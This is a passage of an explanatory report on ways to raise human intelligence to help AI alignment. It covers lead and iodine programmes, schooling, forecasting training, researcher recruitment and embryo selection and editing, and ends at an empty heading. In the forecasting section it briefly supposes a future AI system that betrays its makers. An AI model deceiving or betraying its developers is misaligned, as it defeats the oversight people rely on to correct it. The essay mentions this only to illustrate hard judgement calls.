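Every country has now banned leaded petrol for cars, but lead is still in many ordinary goods. AFP (2023) reports that the charity Pure Earth tested 5,000 samples of consumer goods and food in 25 developing countries and found high rates of contamination in metal pots, ceramic cookware, paint, cosmetics and toys. Nobody yet knows how much each source adds to the lead in children's blood, so it is hard to say which to tackle first.

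The table takes blood levels from Crawfurd and colleagues and converts them to IQ points at 1.8 points per log unit.

| Place and method | Blood lead before | After | Implied gain per child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zamfara, Nigeria: cleaning polluted soil | 149 | 15 | 4.1 points |
| Dominican Republic: cleaning soil at a former smelter | 20.6 | 5.3 | 2.4 points |
| Bangladesh: covering soil, cleaning houses | 22.6 | 14.8 | 0.8 points |
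| Georgia: testing children, advising parents | 9.6 | 6.8 | 0.6 points |
| China: educating parents | 10.1 | 7.9 | 0.4 points |

Only the Chinese programme had a randomised control group. Evaluations of the others compared blood lead before and after, which can overstate a programme's effect because children's blood lead falls with age anyway. In the cohorts that Lanphear's team pooled, it roughly halved between its peak and school age. The large gains also came from expensive work on a few badly polluted sites, and most exposed children do not live near such a site.

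Lead in spices is cheaper to eliminate, because it often comes from a few people in the supply chain. In Bangladesh, turmeric processors had been adding lead chromate, a yellow pigment, to improve the colour. After researchers traced it, officials fined sellers and publicised the danger. Forsyth and colleagues (2023) found detectable lead in 47% of market samples in 2019 and in none in 2021, and median blood lead among mill workers fell by 30%. A 30% fall in children's blood lead would add about 0.6 IQ points per child, though the study did not test children.

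The evidence on paint is weaker. Fewer than half of countries have confirmed binding limits on lead in paint, according to a World Health Organization assessment reported by allAfrica (2026). Laws on new paint are cheap to pass, but they leave old paint in place, so their benefit builds up slowly. Crawfurd and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found no studies of any measure against lead in consumer products. The evidence on cookware is similarly weak.

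### Iodine

The worst harm from iodine deficiency is cretinism, a severe disability of mind and movement. Researchers established this link half a century ago. In the highlands of Papua New Guinea, Pharoah, Buttfield and Hetzel (1971) gave some families injections of iodised oil and others injections of salt water. Cretinism affected 26 of 534 children in the salt water group and 7 of 498 in the iodine group. Most of the mothers of those 7 children were already pregnant when they were injected.

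Effects on people without obvious disability are harder to estimate. Qian and colleagues (2005) combined Chinese studies and found that children in severely deficient areas scored 12.5 points lower than children with enough iodine, and that children whose mothers had received iodine before and during pregnancy scored 8.7 points higher than those whose mothers had not. Poverty may explain part of these gaps, because the most deficient villages are often remote and mountainous.

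The American evidence avoids some of that problem. Companies began selling iodised salt in 1924, and it spread quickly across regions that had differed greatly in natural iodine. Feyrer, Politi and Weil (2017) had no IQ scores, so they looked at which wartime recruits entered the Army Air Forces, which took men with higher test scores than the ground forces did. Men from the most deficient places were more likely to enter the air forces if they were born after iodisation. The economists inferred that iodisation had raised IQ by about 15 points in the most deficient quarter of the population and by about 3.5 points in the country as a whole. They also found a rise in deaths from thyroid disease among older people, whose bodies had adapted to low iodine. The 15-point estimate depends on many inferences, but it is consistent with the Chinese results.

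The evidence for treating mild iodine deficiency is mixed. Gowachirapant and colleagues (2017) gave iodine or a placebo to 832 mildly deficient pregnant women in Bangalore and Bangkok and found no difference in their children's development at age five or six. Gordon and colleagues (2009) found a gain of 0.19 standard deviations, about 3 IQ points, in mildly deficient New Zealand children aged 10 to 13 who took iodine tablets for 28 weeks. This suggests that a current shortage can slow thinking and that iodine can reverse the effect. The children were tested at the end of the 28 weeks, so it is not known whether the gain lasted.

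### Iron, food and breast milk

In trials, the effect of iron supplements on cognition depends on who receives them. Low and colleagues (2013) combined trials in primary schools and found that iron raised the IQ of anaemic children by 4.6 points (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 8.9). Giving iron to all babies has been less effective. Pasricha and colleagues (2021) gave 3,300 infants in rural Bangladesh iron syrup, a powder of iron and other nutrients, or a placebo for three months. Anaemia became less common, but neither product improved cognitive scores immediately after treatment or nine months later.

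The most encouraging evidence on food comes from four villages in Guatemala. From 1969 to 1977, two villages offered a protein-rich gruel and two offered a sweet drink without protein. Maluccio and colleagues (2009) traced the children as adults and found that those who had been offered the gruel as infants scored about a quarter of a standard deviation higher in reading and reasoning, or nearly 4 IQ points. But with only two villages in each group, a better teacher or a new road in one of them could explain part of the difference.

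For two years, researchers in Jamaica gave 129 stunted toddlers extra milk formula, weekly play sessions with a health worker, both, or neither. Both treatments helped at first. The benefit of the milk had disappeared by age 11, but the effects of the play sessions lasted into the participants' twenties.

The IQ gain from encouraging breastfeeding also faded with age. Kramer and colleagues (2008) reported on a trial of about 17,000 babies in Belarus, in which some hospitals strongly encouraged mothers to breastfeed. Children from those hospitals scored 5.9 IQ points higher at age six and a half, although the doctors who tested them knew which group they were in. At 16, the only remaining difference was 1.4 points in verbal ability. Estimates of how IQ gains in childhood affect research thirty years later should therefore use adult scores where they exist.

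### What an IQ point costs

The cost per point is the cost per child divided by the average gain per child. Public health agencies commonly estimate that iodising salt costs about five US cents per person a year. In a country with 25 births per 1,000 people a year, iodising salt for 1,000 people costs $50 and protects 25 newborns, or $2 per birth. The other two costs in the table are invented. The range for iodine excludes places where deficiency is too mild for treatment to produce any gain.

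| Programme | Cost per child | Gain per child | Cost per IQ point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iodised salt where deficiency is common | $2 | 0.5 to 3.5 points | $0.60 to $4 |
| Campaign for a lead paint law | $1 | 0.018 to 0.19 points | $5 to $55 |
| Iron tablets for anaemic pupils | $5 | 0.2 to 8.9 points | $0.60 to $30 |

The paint row uses an assumed $1 million campaign that covers a million children and lowers their blood lead by 1% to 10%. The range is so wide because nobody has measured the actual reduction. Salt iodisation is the cheapest option, but it has the least left to do because nearly nine in ten people worldwide already use iodised salt. The rest often live in places that are hard to reach or buy from many small salt producers, so reaching them will cost more.

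Even at the top of the paint range, the cost per IQ point looks small compared with the benefit. The World Bank values the 765 million lost points at $1.4 trillion in lifetime income, or about $1,800 a point. *How Much Economic Productivity Does Lead Exposure Cost the World?*, from LEEP, a charity that campaigns for lead paint laws, gives a lower total of $906 billion. Even at that value, a point is worth more than twenty times the highest cost.

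### Why a higher average adds few top researchers

If everyone gained 3 IQ points, the share of people above 145 would nearly double, from 0.14% to 0.26%. This is because 145 would be 2.8 standard deviations above the new average instead of 3, and the bell curve falls steeply in that range.

But health programmes give large gains to children who have a deficiency and none to the rest, rather than 3 points to everyone. The next table compares four populations in which some harm has lowered the average to 97 and removing it would raise the average to 100. The populations differ in how many people the harm affects.

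| Share affected | Loss for each | Above 145 per million, before | After | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 3 points | 687 | 1,350 | 663 |
| Half | 6 points | 843 | 1,350 | 507 |
| One in five | 15 points | 1,086 | 1,350 | 264 |
| One in ten | 30 points | 1,215 | 1,350 | 135 |

The same 3-point gain in the average adds almost five times as many people above 145 in the first row as in the last. In the last row, nine people in ten never had the deficiency, so they account for nearly everyone above 145 both before and after treatment. Treatment adds only the few who would have been above 145 if they had never had the deficiency.

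Iodine deficiency resembles the third row. Lead exposure is closer to the second, since about half of children in low-income countries have elevated lead levels, and *Low-level lead exposure and children's IQ* (1994) found that the effect was not limited to disadvantaged children. Reducing lead exposure should therefore add more top researchers per point of average IQ gained than correcting iodine deficiency.

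The starting average matters even more. In the countries with the most lead, children typically score one to three standard deviations below those in rich countries on reading and mathematics, largely because of poor schooling and poverty. Raising everyone's IQ score by 3 points adds about 41 people per million above 145 if the population's average is 85, compared with about 1,200 if it is 100. Better schools would increase the gain from the same health programme, and gifted children need them anyway to become researchers.

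Suppose a programme raises the average for 100 million children by 3 points in the pattern of the third row, and one in every thousand of the additional people above 145 goes into alignment work. The programme would then add about 26 alignment researchers. At $5 a point, it would cost $1.5 billion, or $57 million per researcher. At 60 cents a point, it would cost about $7 million per researcher. The one-in-a-thousand figure is a guess, but it would have to be too low by a very large factor for lead removal to compete with hiring people. The small numbers also limit any harm from the additional people who would go into capabilities research instead.

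This arithmetic covers only the first way that abler people might reduce the risk, which is by doing better research. Supporters who hope for better collective decisions should care about average intelligence, which health programmes are good at raising. But the experiments on cooperation compared groups about 20 IQ points apart, and no health programme raises a whole country's average by that much.

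### The twenty-year wait, and what the money buys anyway

A child whose mother gets enough iodine in 2028 will reach her early twenties around 2050. That is the median date for AGI among the Forecasting Research Institute's experts, and it is much later than most forecasts from people who build or closely track AI. Campaigns add a few years to the wait because governments must first pass laws and inspect factories. Treating schoolchildren for anaemia or iodine deficiency would shorten the wait to 10 or 15 years, but the evidence that those gains last is weaker.

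The ordinary case for spending on lead reduction doesn't depend on AI risk. Lead also damages the heart and kidneys. The World Bank attributes 5.5 million adult deaths from cardiovascular disease in 2019 to lead, while the World Health Organization now puts all deaths from lead at more than 3.5 million a year. The estimates differ considerably, but both are in the millions, and governments know how to reduce exposure.

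The ordinary case also depends partly on AI. Most of the $1,800 that an IQ point is worth comes from wages that today's infants would earn between about 2045 and 2090. If AI made most human work worthless before then, that part of the benefit would largely vanish, as would the benefit to alignment. Removing lead would still protect the hearts of people who are already adults, and a clearer mind would still be worth something to the person who has it. Those are good reasons to pay for lead removal and iodised salt out of a health budget, where they compete with vaccines and malaria nets.

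## Schooling, training in judgement, and finding talent

Schooling also raises IQ scores, but it costs much more than iodine and takes just as long to produce benefits. Other kinds of education work sooner. A scholarship for a gifted teenager could produce a researcher in five to ten years, and a course for adults can change how they make decisions within months. These faster options raise general ability less and depend more on using the ability people already have.

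### What a year of school adds

Clever children tend to stay in education longer, so a simple comparison of graduates with early leavers exaggerates how much education raises intelligence. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How much does education improve intelligence?*, combined 42 datasets on 615,812 people, all from studies that used one of three comparisons meant to avoid this bias.

| Who the studies compared | Average age when tested | IQ points per extra year | After correcting for publication bias |
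|---|---|---|---|
| People with similar childhood scores but different amounts of education | 63 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| People affected and not affected by a change in compulsory schooling | 48 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Children born just before and just after the cutoff date for starting school | 10 | 5.2 | 4.2 |

The largest figure is the least useful for predicting what adults will be able to do. It comes from studies that compare children on either side of a school-entry cutoff date, who are almost the same age but have had different amounts of school. Researchers estimate how much of the gap in scores comes from age and credit the rest to schooling. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found no study of this kind that checked whether the gain lasted into adulthood. The gain was also larger on tests of school subjects (6.2 points) than on other tests (3.8), so part of it reflects what teachers had taught.

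Changes in the law give better evidence, because pupils and parents did not choose them. Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine between 1955 and 1972, and some districts made the change well before others. Brinch and Galloway, whose study is included in the meta-analysis, used men's scores on the test they took when entering military service. They estimated a gain of 3.7 IQ points for each extra year of school. That is higher than the average for such studies, and it applies only to pupils who would otherwise have left as soon as they could.

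The estimate from people with similar childhood scores is probably too high, because a childhood test measures ability imperfectly (Eriksson, Sorjonen and colleagues, 2024, *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability*). If two children get the same score and only one later goes to university, that child was probably slightly more able to begin with, and the comparison counts that difference as an effect of university. When Eriksson and colleagues corrected for this in a British dataset, and for a numeracy test too coarse to separate the most able adults, the gain fell to 0.4 points for each year of higher education, with somewhat more of it in the first two years.

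One or two points a year is therefore a reasonable estimate for compulsory schooling, and less for university. Nobody has established whether the gains from successive years add up.

Laws that keep reluctant pupils in school do little to produce exceptional researchers, since few of those pupils were close to becoming one. Future researchers already spend about twenty years in education, and another year would delay their first useful work by a year. Extra schooling is also expensive. Rich countries typically spend more than $10,000 per pupil per year, which is more than $5,000 per IQ point if the year adds two points. Iodised salt costs at most $4 per point. Donors who want to raise IQ should therefore fund something other than schooling, though school provides much more than IQ points.

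### General ability or particular skills

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the common factor *g*, for general intelligence. A year of school might raise *g*, or it might only teach separate skills that appear on IQ tests. Alignment is an unfamiliar problem, so improving only familiar skills would help much less than raising *g*.

Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015), in *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability, or in Specific Skills?*, followed 1,091 Scots, most of whom had taken an intelligence test at 11. At about 70, the participants took ten varied tests. The researchers compared three statistical models of education's effect on these scores, all of which adjusted for the score at 11. In the first, education raised general cognitive ability (*g*), which in turn raised the test scores. In the second, education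 raised *g* and also directly raised scores on certain tests. In the third, which fitted best, education had no effect on *g* but was linked directly to better scores on seven of the tests. It was not linked to better scores on the other three, which involved holding numbers, letters or positions in mind.

Evidence from children looks more favourable. Judd, Sauce and Klingberg (2022), in *Schooling substantially improves intelligence*, studied 6,567 children aged 9 to 11 and found that schooling improved working memory and reasoning about new problems, as well as knowledge. *Education Is Positively and Causally Linked With Spatial Navigation Ability* used changes in the school-leaving age to show that education improves navigation in a virtual world, a skill hardly any school teaches. However, a large natural experiment, *No effect of additional education on long-term brain structure*, found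 no lasting structural differences from extra education. This counts against the idea that schooling raises general ability by changing the brain's structure, though people can learn a great deal without changes that a scanner would detect.

The dispute is partly about what *g* is. If it is a single underlying capacity, the Scottish result suggests that schooling does not change it. But some psychologists think *g* results from mental skills helping one another grow. On that view, a child who learns to read well, and so reasons better about what she reads, has gained in general ability, because general ability grows only in this way. Neither view would justify treating two IQ points from schooling as equal to two from removing lead when estimating how many more top researchers a population will have.

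### Why early gains fade

Preschool programmes start even earlier and have produced some of the largest IQ gains on record, but most of the gains do not last. The Infant Health and Development Program is a good example because it was large and randomised, and researchers followed the children for 18 years. In the 1980s, it enrolled 985 premature, low-birth-weight babies at eight American sites. About a third received home visits from birth and full-day places at a child development centre from age one to three. The others received only medical follow-up.

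At age three, when the programme ended, the heavier participants (2,001 to 2,500 grams at birth) were about 13 IQ points ahead of similar children who had not taken part. The lighter participants were about 7 points ahead. *Results at age 8 years of early intervention for low-birth-weight premature infants* (McCarton, Brooks-Gunn and colleagues, 1997) found that by eight the advantage was about 4 points for the heavier group and had disappeared for the lighter one. At 18, the heavier group still did slightly better in vocabulary and mathematics. Teachers College's *Early Education Program Provides Long-Term Benefits for Low Birth Weight Infants* (2006) presents this as a lasting success, though most of the early gain had disappeared.

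Cognitive gains commonly fade after a programme ends. According to *Timing Matters*, which cites a broad meta-analysis, each point of cognitive gain at the end of a programme predicts a gain of 0.45 points after six to twelve months and 0.18 after one to two years. At that rate, a programme that added 5 IQ points would leave a gain of less than one point after one to two years. Hart, Bailey and colleagues found in *Fadeout and Persistence of Intervention Impacts on Social-Emotional and Cognitive Skills* that larger initial effects faded more.

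Researchers have suggested that gains last longer if a programme starts earlier, runs for longer, involves parents or reaches poorer children. Watts, Hart and Bailey (2025), in *How General is Educational Intervention Fadeout?*, tested ideas of this kind on 87 randomised trials and found that such features explained little of why some programmes' effects lasted and others' did not. *The Nuffield Early Language Intervention (NELI) programme is associated with lasting improvements* reports an exception to the usual fadeout, in which a gain of 0.33 standard deviations in young children's language fell only to 0.22 at follow-up. Both groups kept improving, but the children who missed the programme improved faster and partly caught up.

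The gains from ordinary schooling seem to last longer than those from preschool programmes. Ritchie and colleagues describe a 1947 British law that raised the school leaving age from 14 to 15. At around 70, people who were covered by the law did better on memory tests than people born slightly too early for it. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob suggest that more education may lead to more demanding jobs, which then preserve the gain. If so, following a preschool programme with something equally demanding would make its gains last longer, but it would also cost more.

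### Gifted people who never become researchers

Yudkowsky objected in 2008 that it may be better to find an extremely smart living person than to create one. His objection is stronger if many such people are doing something else, as two studies suggest.

*Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020) followed the careers of people who had competed as teenagers in the International Mathematical Olympiad, where all contestants attempt the same problems. Those who excelled were especially likely to advance mathematics later. But participants from low-income countries later produced 34% fewer publications and received 56% fewer citations than participants from rich countries with the same Olympiad scores. The gap may understate the loss, because a teenager who reaches a given score with less coaching probably has more talent.

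Bell, Chetty and colleagues (2017), in *Who becomes an inventor in America?*, linked patents to tax records for 1.2 million inventors. Children from the richest 1% of families were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from the poorer half, and differences in early test scores explained little of this gap. Growing up around inventors made children more likely to become inventors themselves. Girls became more likely to invent in a particular field if they had grown up near women who invented in that field. Better schools would not produce so narrow an effect, so Bell and colleagues attribute it to role models or personal contacts. They call the people who never had that exposure "lost Einsteins".

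The following estimate of what donors could add uses some invented numbers. About 600 teenagers compete in the Olympiad each year. Suppose 60 of them come from low-income countries, and a donor gives each a $200,000 university scholarship that closes the whole gap in output with rich-country participants. The scholarships would add 60 × 0.34, or about 20 times the publications of an average rich-country participant, and 60 × 0.56, or about 34 times the citations. They would cost $12 million in total, or between $350,000 and $600,000 for each additional researcher's worth of output.

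That is a good price for science in general. But if only one in a hundred of these people works on alignment, the cost per alignment researcher is $36 million to $59 million, which is no better than the less favourable estimate for childhood health. If one in ten does, the cost is $3.6 million to $5.9 million. For a donor concerned about AI, the winners' choice of subject therefore matters most, and the study of inventors suggests that meeting people who work on a subject affects that choice. AI companies also value Olympiad medals, and they too can introduce gifted teenagers to their work.

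The Olympiad finds only a small part of the talent that exists. Of the 140 million children born each year, about 17,000 would score above 145 if the average IQ worldwide is 90, and about 190,000 would if it is 100. Many live in places with no mathematics competition and no teacher who would recognise their talent. A wider search would reach more of them, but finding and teaching each one would cost more than helping a teenager who has already qualified for an international contest.

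A 16-year-old who wins a scholarship this year could be doing useful research in five to ten years. That is quick compared with most kinds of augmentation, but forecasters disagree about whether it is quick enough. The Forecasting Research Institute's survey suggests that AGI will probably take more than ten years, while Halstead expects an automated coder well before then.

### Can adults learn better judgement?

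Deciding whether an AI system is safe requires judgement as much as raw ability. The best evidence that people can learn judgement comes from forecasting. After American intelligence agencies wrongly reported that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, an agency that funds intelligence research ran forecasting tournaments between 2011 and 2015. Five university teams competed to predict events such as whether Russia would test a long-range missile by a certain date. The winner was the Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers.

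The project also ran an experiment inside the tournament, randomly assigning volunteers each year to receive training or not. The course took at most an hour and taught forecasters to start with how often an outcome had occurred in a set of similar past events (a comparison class). It also covered averaging independent estimates, revising a forecast in proportion to new evidence, and watching for common biases. Everyone then forecast for about nine months, choosing which of 100 to 150 questions to answer.

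The project measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the probabilities a forecaster gives and what happens. Someone who gives 60% to an event that then occurs scores (1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.4)², or 0.32. Scores range from 0, for complete confidence in the right answer, to 2, for complete confidence in the wrong one. Trained forecasters scored 10% better than untrained ones in the first year, 12% in the second, 6% in the third and 7% in the fourth. Giving the event in the example about 62% instead of 60% would improve the score by 10%.

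That is a small gain, but an impressive one for an hour of training. The trained group was still ahead at the end of each season, and it had not spent more time on the task in the final year, the year in which the project compared the two groups' hours. Forecasts that used comparison classes were the most accurate. Neither a module on political science nor a previous year's experience of the tournament brought a measurable benefit. One reason for caution is that the analysis covered only people who forecast on more than 30 questions in a year. If the course put off less committed people, the training would look more effective than it was. Most of the volunteers were also well-educated men with an interest in world affairs.

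*Forecasting tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) attributes the project's success to training, teamwork, prediction markets, better methods of combining forecasts, and elite teams of the best performers, the "superforecasters". People who scored higher on reasoning tests also tended to make more accurate forecasts, so selecting good judges and training them are both worthwhile.

It is less clear that any of this helps with AI. The tournament's questions had definite answers within months, so forecasters could see their mistakes. Someone judging whether a future system would betray its makers may get no answer until it is too late, and there is no obvious class of past events to start from. Todd found that superforecasters have a poor record on AI progress. Starting from how often similar things have happened before works well when the future resembles the past, but it may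 mislead people about a technology changing unusually fast.

Courses that aim to improve thinking in general have a weaker record. Telling people about their biases helps least, and attempts to reduce confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes, have had mixed results at best. Teaching people a specific way to check their reasoning works better. Statistics courses also seem to help, but most of that evidence compares students who chose different subjects. In England, an early trial of philosophy lessons for primary pupils reported modest gains in reading and mathematics, but a later, larger trial found none. The Center for Applied Rationality, a Californian charity with close ties to AI safety researchers, surveyed participants before its workshops and about a year later. They reported improvements, but without a control group it is hard to know how much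 the workshops contributed.

Even so, forecasting training is cheap enough to be worth trying on people who make decisions about AI. If an official's time costs $100 an hour, an hour's training for 10,000 officials would cost about $1 million. Unlike most investments in human ability, it would take effect before the next budget. A donor could test it in a randomised trial, using questions about AI regulation.

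### Moving able adults into AI safety

The quickest way to add capable people to alignment research is to recruit them from other fields. Career advice and grants help people make this move, as do fellowships such as MATS, which pairs newcomers with experienced AI safety researchers for a few months. A physicist or programmer may need only months of retraining to become useful.

If a fellowship costs $60,000 a person and half of the fellows stay in the field, each researcher who stays costs $120,000. If half of those who stay would have joined anyway, each additional researcher costs $240,000, still far below the millions that the estimates for childhood health and Olympiad scholarships imply. The difference arises almost entirely because a fellowship can select people who want to work on alignment, whereas a health programme has no control over which careers children later choose.

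However, these programmes do not make anyone more intelligent, and they are already part of the work that alignment funders pay for. A donor who moves money from research grants to fellowships changes how the alignment budget is spent but does not hedge against that work failing. Recruiting more people will not solve alignment if it turns out to be too hard for anyone now alive.

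## Choosing and editing the genes of embryos

Reprogenetics, which means choosing or editing the genes of embryos, is the main proposal for producing more capable people in case AI alignment is too hard for anyone now alive. Companies already sell a service that ranks a couple's embryos by predicted IQ, with an expected gain of a few points. Methods that might add 30 points or more depend on biological steps that nobody has yet mastered.

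### How embryo selection works

Embryo selection begins with in vitro fertilisation (IVF). A doctor collects eggs from the mother's ovaries, and a laboratory fertilises them and grows the embryos for about five days. Staff remove a few cells from each embryo and read their DNA. A company then calculates a polygenic score for each embryo, and the parents choose which one to transfer to the womb. *A Peter Thiel-backed startup says its AI can find a 14-point IQ* (Komando, 2026) describes the service of Nucleus Genomics, a New York company. For about $6,000 on top of the cost of IVF, the company compares up to 20 embryos at more than 7 million positions in their DNA and ranks them without changing them.

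To build the score, researchers compare the DNA of hundreds of thousands of people with their test results and estimate how much each common genetic variant raises or lowers the trait. Each effect is tiny, so only their sum is useful. Let *R*² be the share of the population's variation in IQ that the score explains. The average gain from choosing the best of *n* embryos is then

expected gain = (expected best of *n*) × √(*R*²/2) × 15

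The first term is how far the highest of *n* random draws from a bell curve lies above the average, in standard deviations. For ten draws it is 1.54. The second term is the spread of the score among siblings. *R*² is halved because only about half of the population's genetic variation appears among the children of one couple. Multiplying by 15 converts the result to IQ points.

If the score explains 10% of the variation, its standard deviation among siblings is √0.05 × 15, or about 3.4 points. The best of ten embryos would then average 1.54 × 3.4, or about 5 points, more than an embryo chosen at random. The table gives other cases.

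| Embryos | Expected best, in standard deviations | Score explains 10% | Score explains 19% | Score explains 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.9 points | 2.6 points | 4.2 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 3.9 | 5.4 | 8.7 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 5.2 | 7.1 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 8.4 | 11.6 | 18.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 10.9 | 15.0 | 24.3 |

*Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014) gives the best-known estimates, which match the last column for 2, 10, 100 and 1,000 embryos. These figures are upper limits because they assume that parents know the effect of every relevant genetic variant, including rare ones that today's scores mostly miss. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* estimates that selecting among ten embryos using only common variants could add at most 9 IQ points, because these variants explain only about a third of the variation in IQ scores.

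Most couples will gain less than the table suggests. Many have only two or three healthy embryos, and the best one may fail to implant. If each transfer has a 50% chance of producing a baby and the parents transfer the embryos in ranked order, the average gain from ten embryos falls from 5.2 points to just under 4. Further rounds of IVF would provide more embryos, but going from 10 to 100 raises the gain by only about 60%.

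### What the companies claim

In September 2026 Nucleus announced a model that it said could "optimize" embryos for 14 IQ points. Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies* (2026), citing the company's whitepaper, reports that the expected difference between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring of ten embryos is 14.3 points. The expected gain from choosing the highest-scoring embryo rather than a random one is half that, about 7 points. With five embryos, it is about 5 points.

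The whitepaper's arithmetic is consistent with the formula. MeteoWeb's *Selezione genetica degli embrioni per quoziente intellettivo* (2026) reports that the score explains about 19% of the variation, and the 19% column gives 7.1 points for ten embryos and 5.4 for five. The advertised number is twice the useful one. Even so, the claimed gain is about double the 2.5 points with five embryos and 3 with ten that Karavani and colleagues estimated in *Cell* in 2019, when scores were weaker.

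The 19% figure is harder to verify. A score built from data on unrelated people partly reflects their circumstances. If people with a certain ancestry are richer and go to better schools, a variant common among them will appear to raise IQ even if it has no effect. Including such a variant helps predict the IQs of strangers but is useless for choosing between two embryos with the same parents. Companies therefore have to test their scores on pairs of siblings, as Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* explains.

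King's College London's *What do polygenic scores really predict* describes a study that compared twins with each other at ages from 7 to 26. The resulting paper, *Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs for Intelligence, Cognitive Abilities*, attributed about half of polygenic scores' predictive power for cognitive traits to differences between families. That share was smaller for height and body mass. If a score explains only half as much variation within families, the expected gain from selecting embryos falls by 29%.

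Herasight, a rival of Nucleus, reports a much smaller loss. In *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* (2026), its researchers tested a new score on 4,642 pairs of siblings in the UK Biobank, a large British health database. The score's correlation with a short reasoning test was 0.41 across the population and 0.36 within families, about 88% as large. The test has only 13 questions, and the same person's results vary noticeably from day to day, so the researchers corrected for its reliability, which was 0.61. Dividing by the square root of that figure raised the correlation within families to 0.46. A second sample of 736 pairs of American children gave 0.41.

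The adjustment is reasonable in principle, because parents care about a child's ability, not luck on one short test. With ten embryos, it raises the gain implied by the British figures from about 5.8 points to 7.4. A Herasight scientist has claimed gains of up to 9 points, which would take about 20 embryos even on the adjusted figures.

Nobody outside Herasight can fully check these results, because the company kept secret how it built the score. One of the paper's three reviewers strongly recommended rejecting it unless the method was included, and the journal's editor acknowledged that outsiders could not verify the score's accuracy. The researchers did repeat the analysis with a score built from published data, which supports their general conclusions but not the exact size of the gain. Nucleus also tested its score on about 40,000 British siblings, but a company's whitepaper is weaker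 evidence than an independent replication.

The American advertising industry's watchdog told Nucleus in September 2026 to stop implying that it could accurately identify the embryo with the highest IQ. Nucleus said it would appeal. Selecting embryos by their scores could still raise IQ on average. But if siblings' IQs correlate at 0.45, a typical figure, a score as good as Nucleus claims would pick the more intelligent of two future siblings only about 64% of the time. Most of the difference between siblings comes from genes the score misses and from what happens to them after conception.

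These gains are too small and too expensive to do much about AI risk. About 2% of American babies, roughly 72,000 a year, are conceived through IVF. If all of them gained 5 IQ points from an average of 100, about 180 more each year would score above 145. At $6,000 per family, that is about $2.4 million for each additional person above 145. If one in a thousand of those people then worked on alignment, as in the estimate for childhood health, each additional alignment researcher would cost $2.4 billion. Parents would pay most of this, but a donor who paid even 1% would spend $24 million per researcher.

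### Routes to a gain of 30 points or more

Selecting the best of 1,000 embryos would add only 24 IQ points, even with a perfect polygenic score, so strong augmentation needs something other than a single choice among siblings. Supporters propose four techniques, some of which could be combined.

The first approach is to grow eggs or sperm from body cells. Scientists would turn a skin or blood cell into a stem cell, which can develop into any tissue, and then guide it to become an egg. This would spare women repeated egg collection and provide hundreds of embryos. SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease* reports that Herasight regards the technique as a priority for this reason. Japanese researchers bred healthy mice from such eggs in 2016, though most embryos failed. In 2025, a team in Oregon put the nuclei of human skin cells into donated eggs and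 removed half the chromosomes. About 9% of the fertilised eggs developed for six days, but their chromosomes were abnormal.

Choosing from more embryos gives diminishing returns, but repeating the selection could produce larger gains. Scientists would choose the best embryo, grow stem cells from it, turn those into eggs and sperm, and use them to make the next set of embryos. Each generation would take months instead of decades. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that choosing the best of ten embryos over five rounds could add up to 65 IQ points with perfect knowledge of the genes. Benson-Tilsen favours a version that skips the embryos. Cells in a dish would go through meiosis, the division that shuffles a person's paired chromosomes into single sets for eggs and sperm. Scientists would pick the best sets, combine them and repeat. Harvard researchers have reported getting human stem cells to begin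 meiosis, but this is still far from producing working eggs.

Chromosome selection would instead assemble a genome from the best available chromosomes. Each parent has two copies of every chromosome and passes on a random mixture of them. If scientists could choose the better copy from each of the 22 ordinary pairs in both parents, and the chromosomes mattered equally, the child's score would be about 3.7 standard deviations (44 × 0.56 × √(1/44)) above the couple's average. With a score as good as Herasight's, that is about 25 IQ points. Choosing from more than two people would increase the gain.

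The fourth technique is to edit an embryo's DNA. Existing tools can change a few positions, but intelligence depends on thousands of variants. If each successful edit added a fifth of an IQ point, a gain of 30 points would require 150 edits. If each edit had a 1% chance of causing a serious error, only 22% of embryos would have no serious errors. Scientists could edit stem cells instead and discard the ones with errors, but they would then have to turn the remaining cells into eggs or sperm.

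In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, Benson-Tilsen calculates how much repeated selection could raise IQ. A public genetic score explains more than 12% of the variation in IQ, so he assumes that IQ rises by a third of a standard deviation for each standard deviation of the score. If selection raised the score by ten standard deviations, IQ would rise by about 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 points.

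This would be a huge gain, but it would take an average person to an IQ of 150, which about 1 in 2,300 people already reach and which is far short of the 205 he wants. At the same rate, reaching 205 would require raising the score by 21 standard deviations. The estimate also assumes that the public score predicts IQ as well within families as across the population. If half of its correlation with IQ came from family circumstances, the gain would be 25 points.

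No one has ever had a score ten standard deviations above average, and the highest among everyone alive is probably a little over six. Researchers estimated the effects of variants in people with ordinary mixtures of them, and variants that help separately may not help when a person has nearly all of them. Plant breeding gives some reason for optimism, since breeders took about a century to raise the oil content of maize far beyond that of any plant they started with. But breeders who selected chickens for fast growth also produced birds with weak legs and failing hearts.

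### The missing step

All the routes that pass through stem cells must produce cells with the right epigenomic state, the pattern of chemical marks on DNA that determines which genes are active. Eggs and sperm acquire a special pattern as they mature, including marks that silence the mother's or father's copy of some genes. A cell with the right DNA but the wrong marks may produce an embryo that dies or a child with a growth disorder. Scientists do not fully understand which pattern is needed or how to reproduce it in a dish.

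Benson-Tilsen calls this the main bottleneck. He thinks knowing which genes to choose is already "solved well enough" and making a cell with those genes is probably not very hard. One possible shortcut is to take chromosomes from natural eggs, sperm or newly fertilised embryos, because these chromosomes already have the correct marks. Chromosome selection might use this shortcut, but it needs a safe way to move chosen chromosomes between cells.

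### Editing companies and the law

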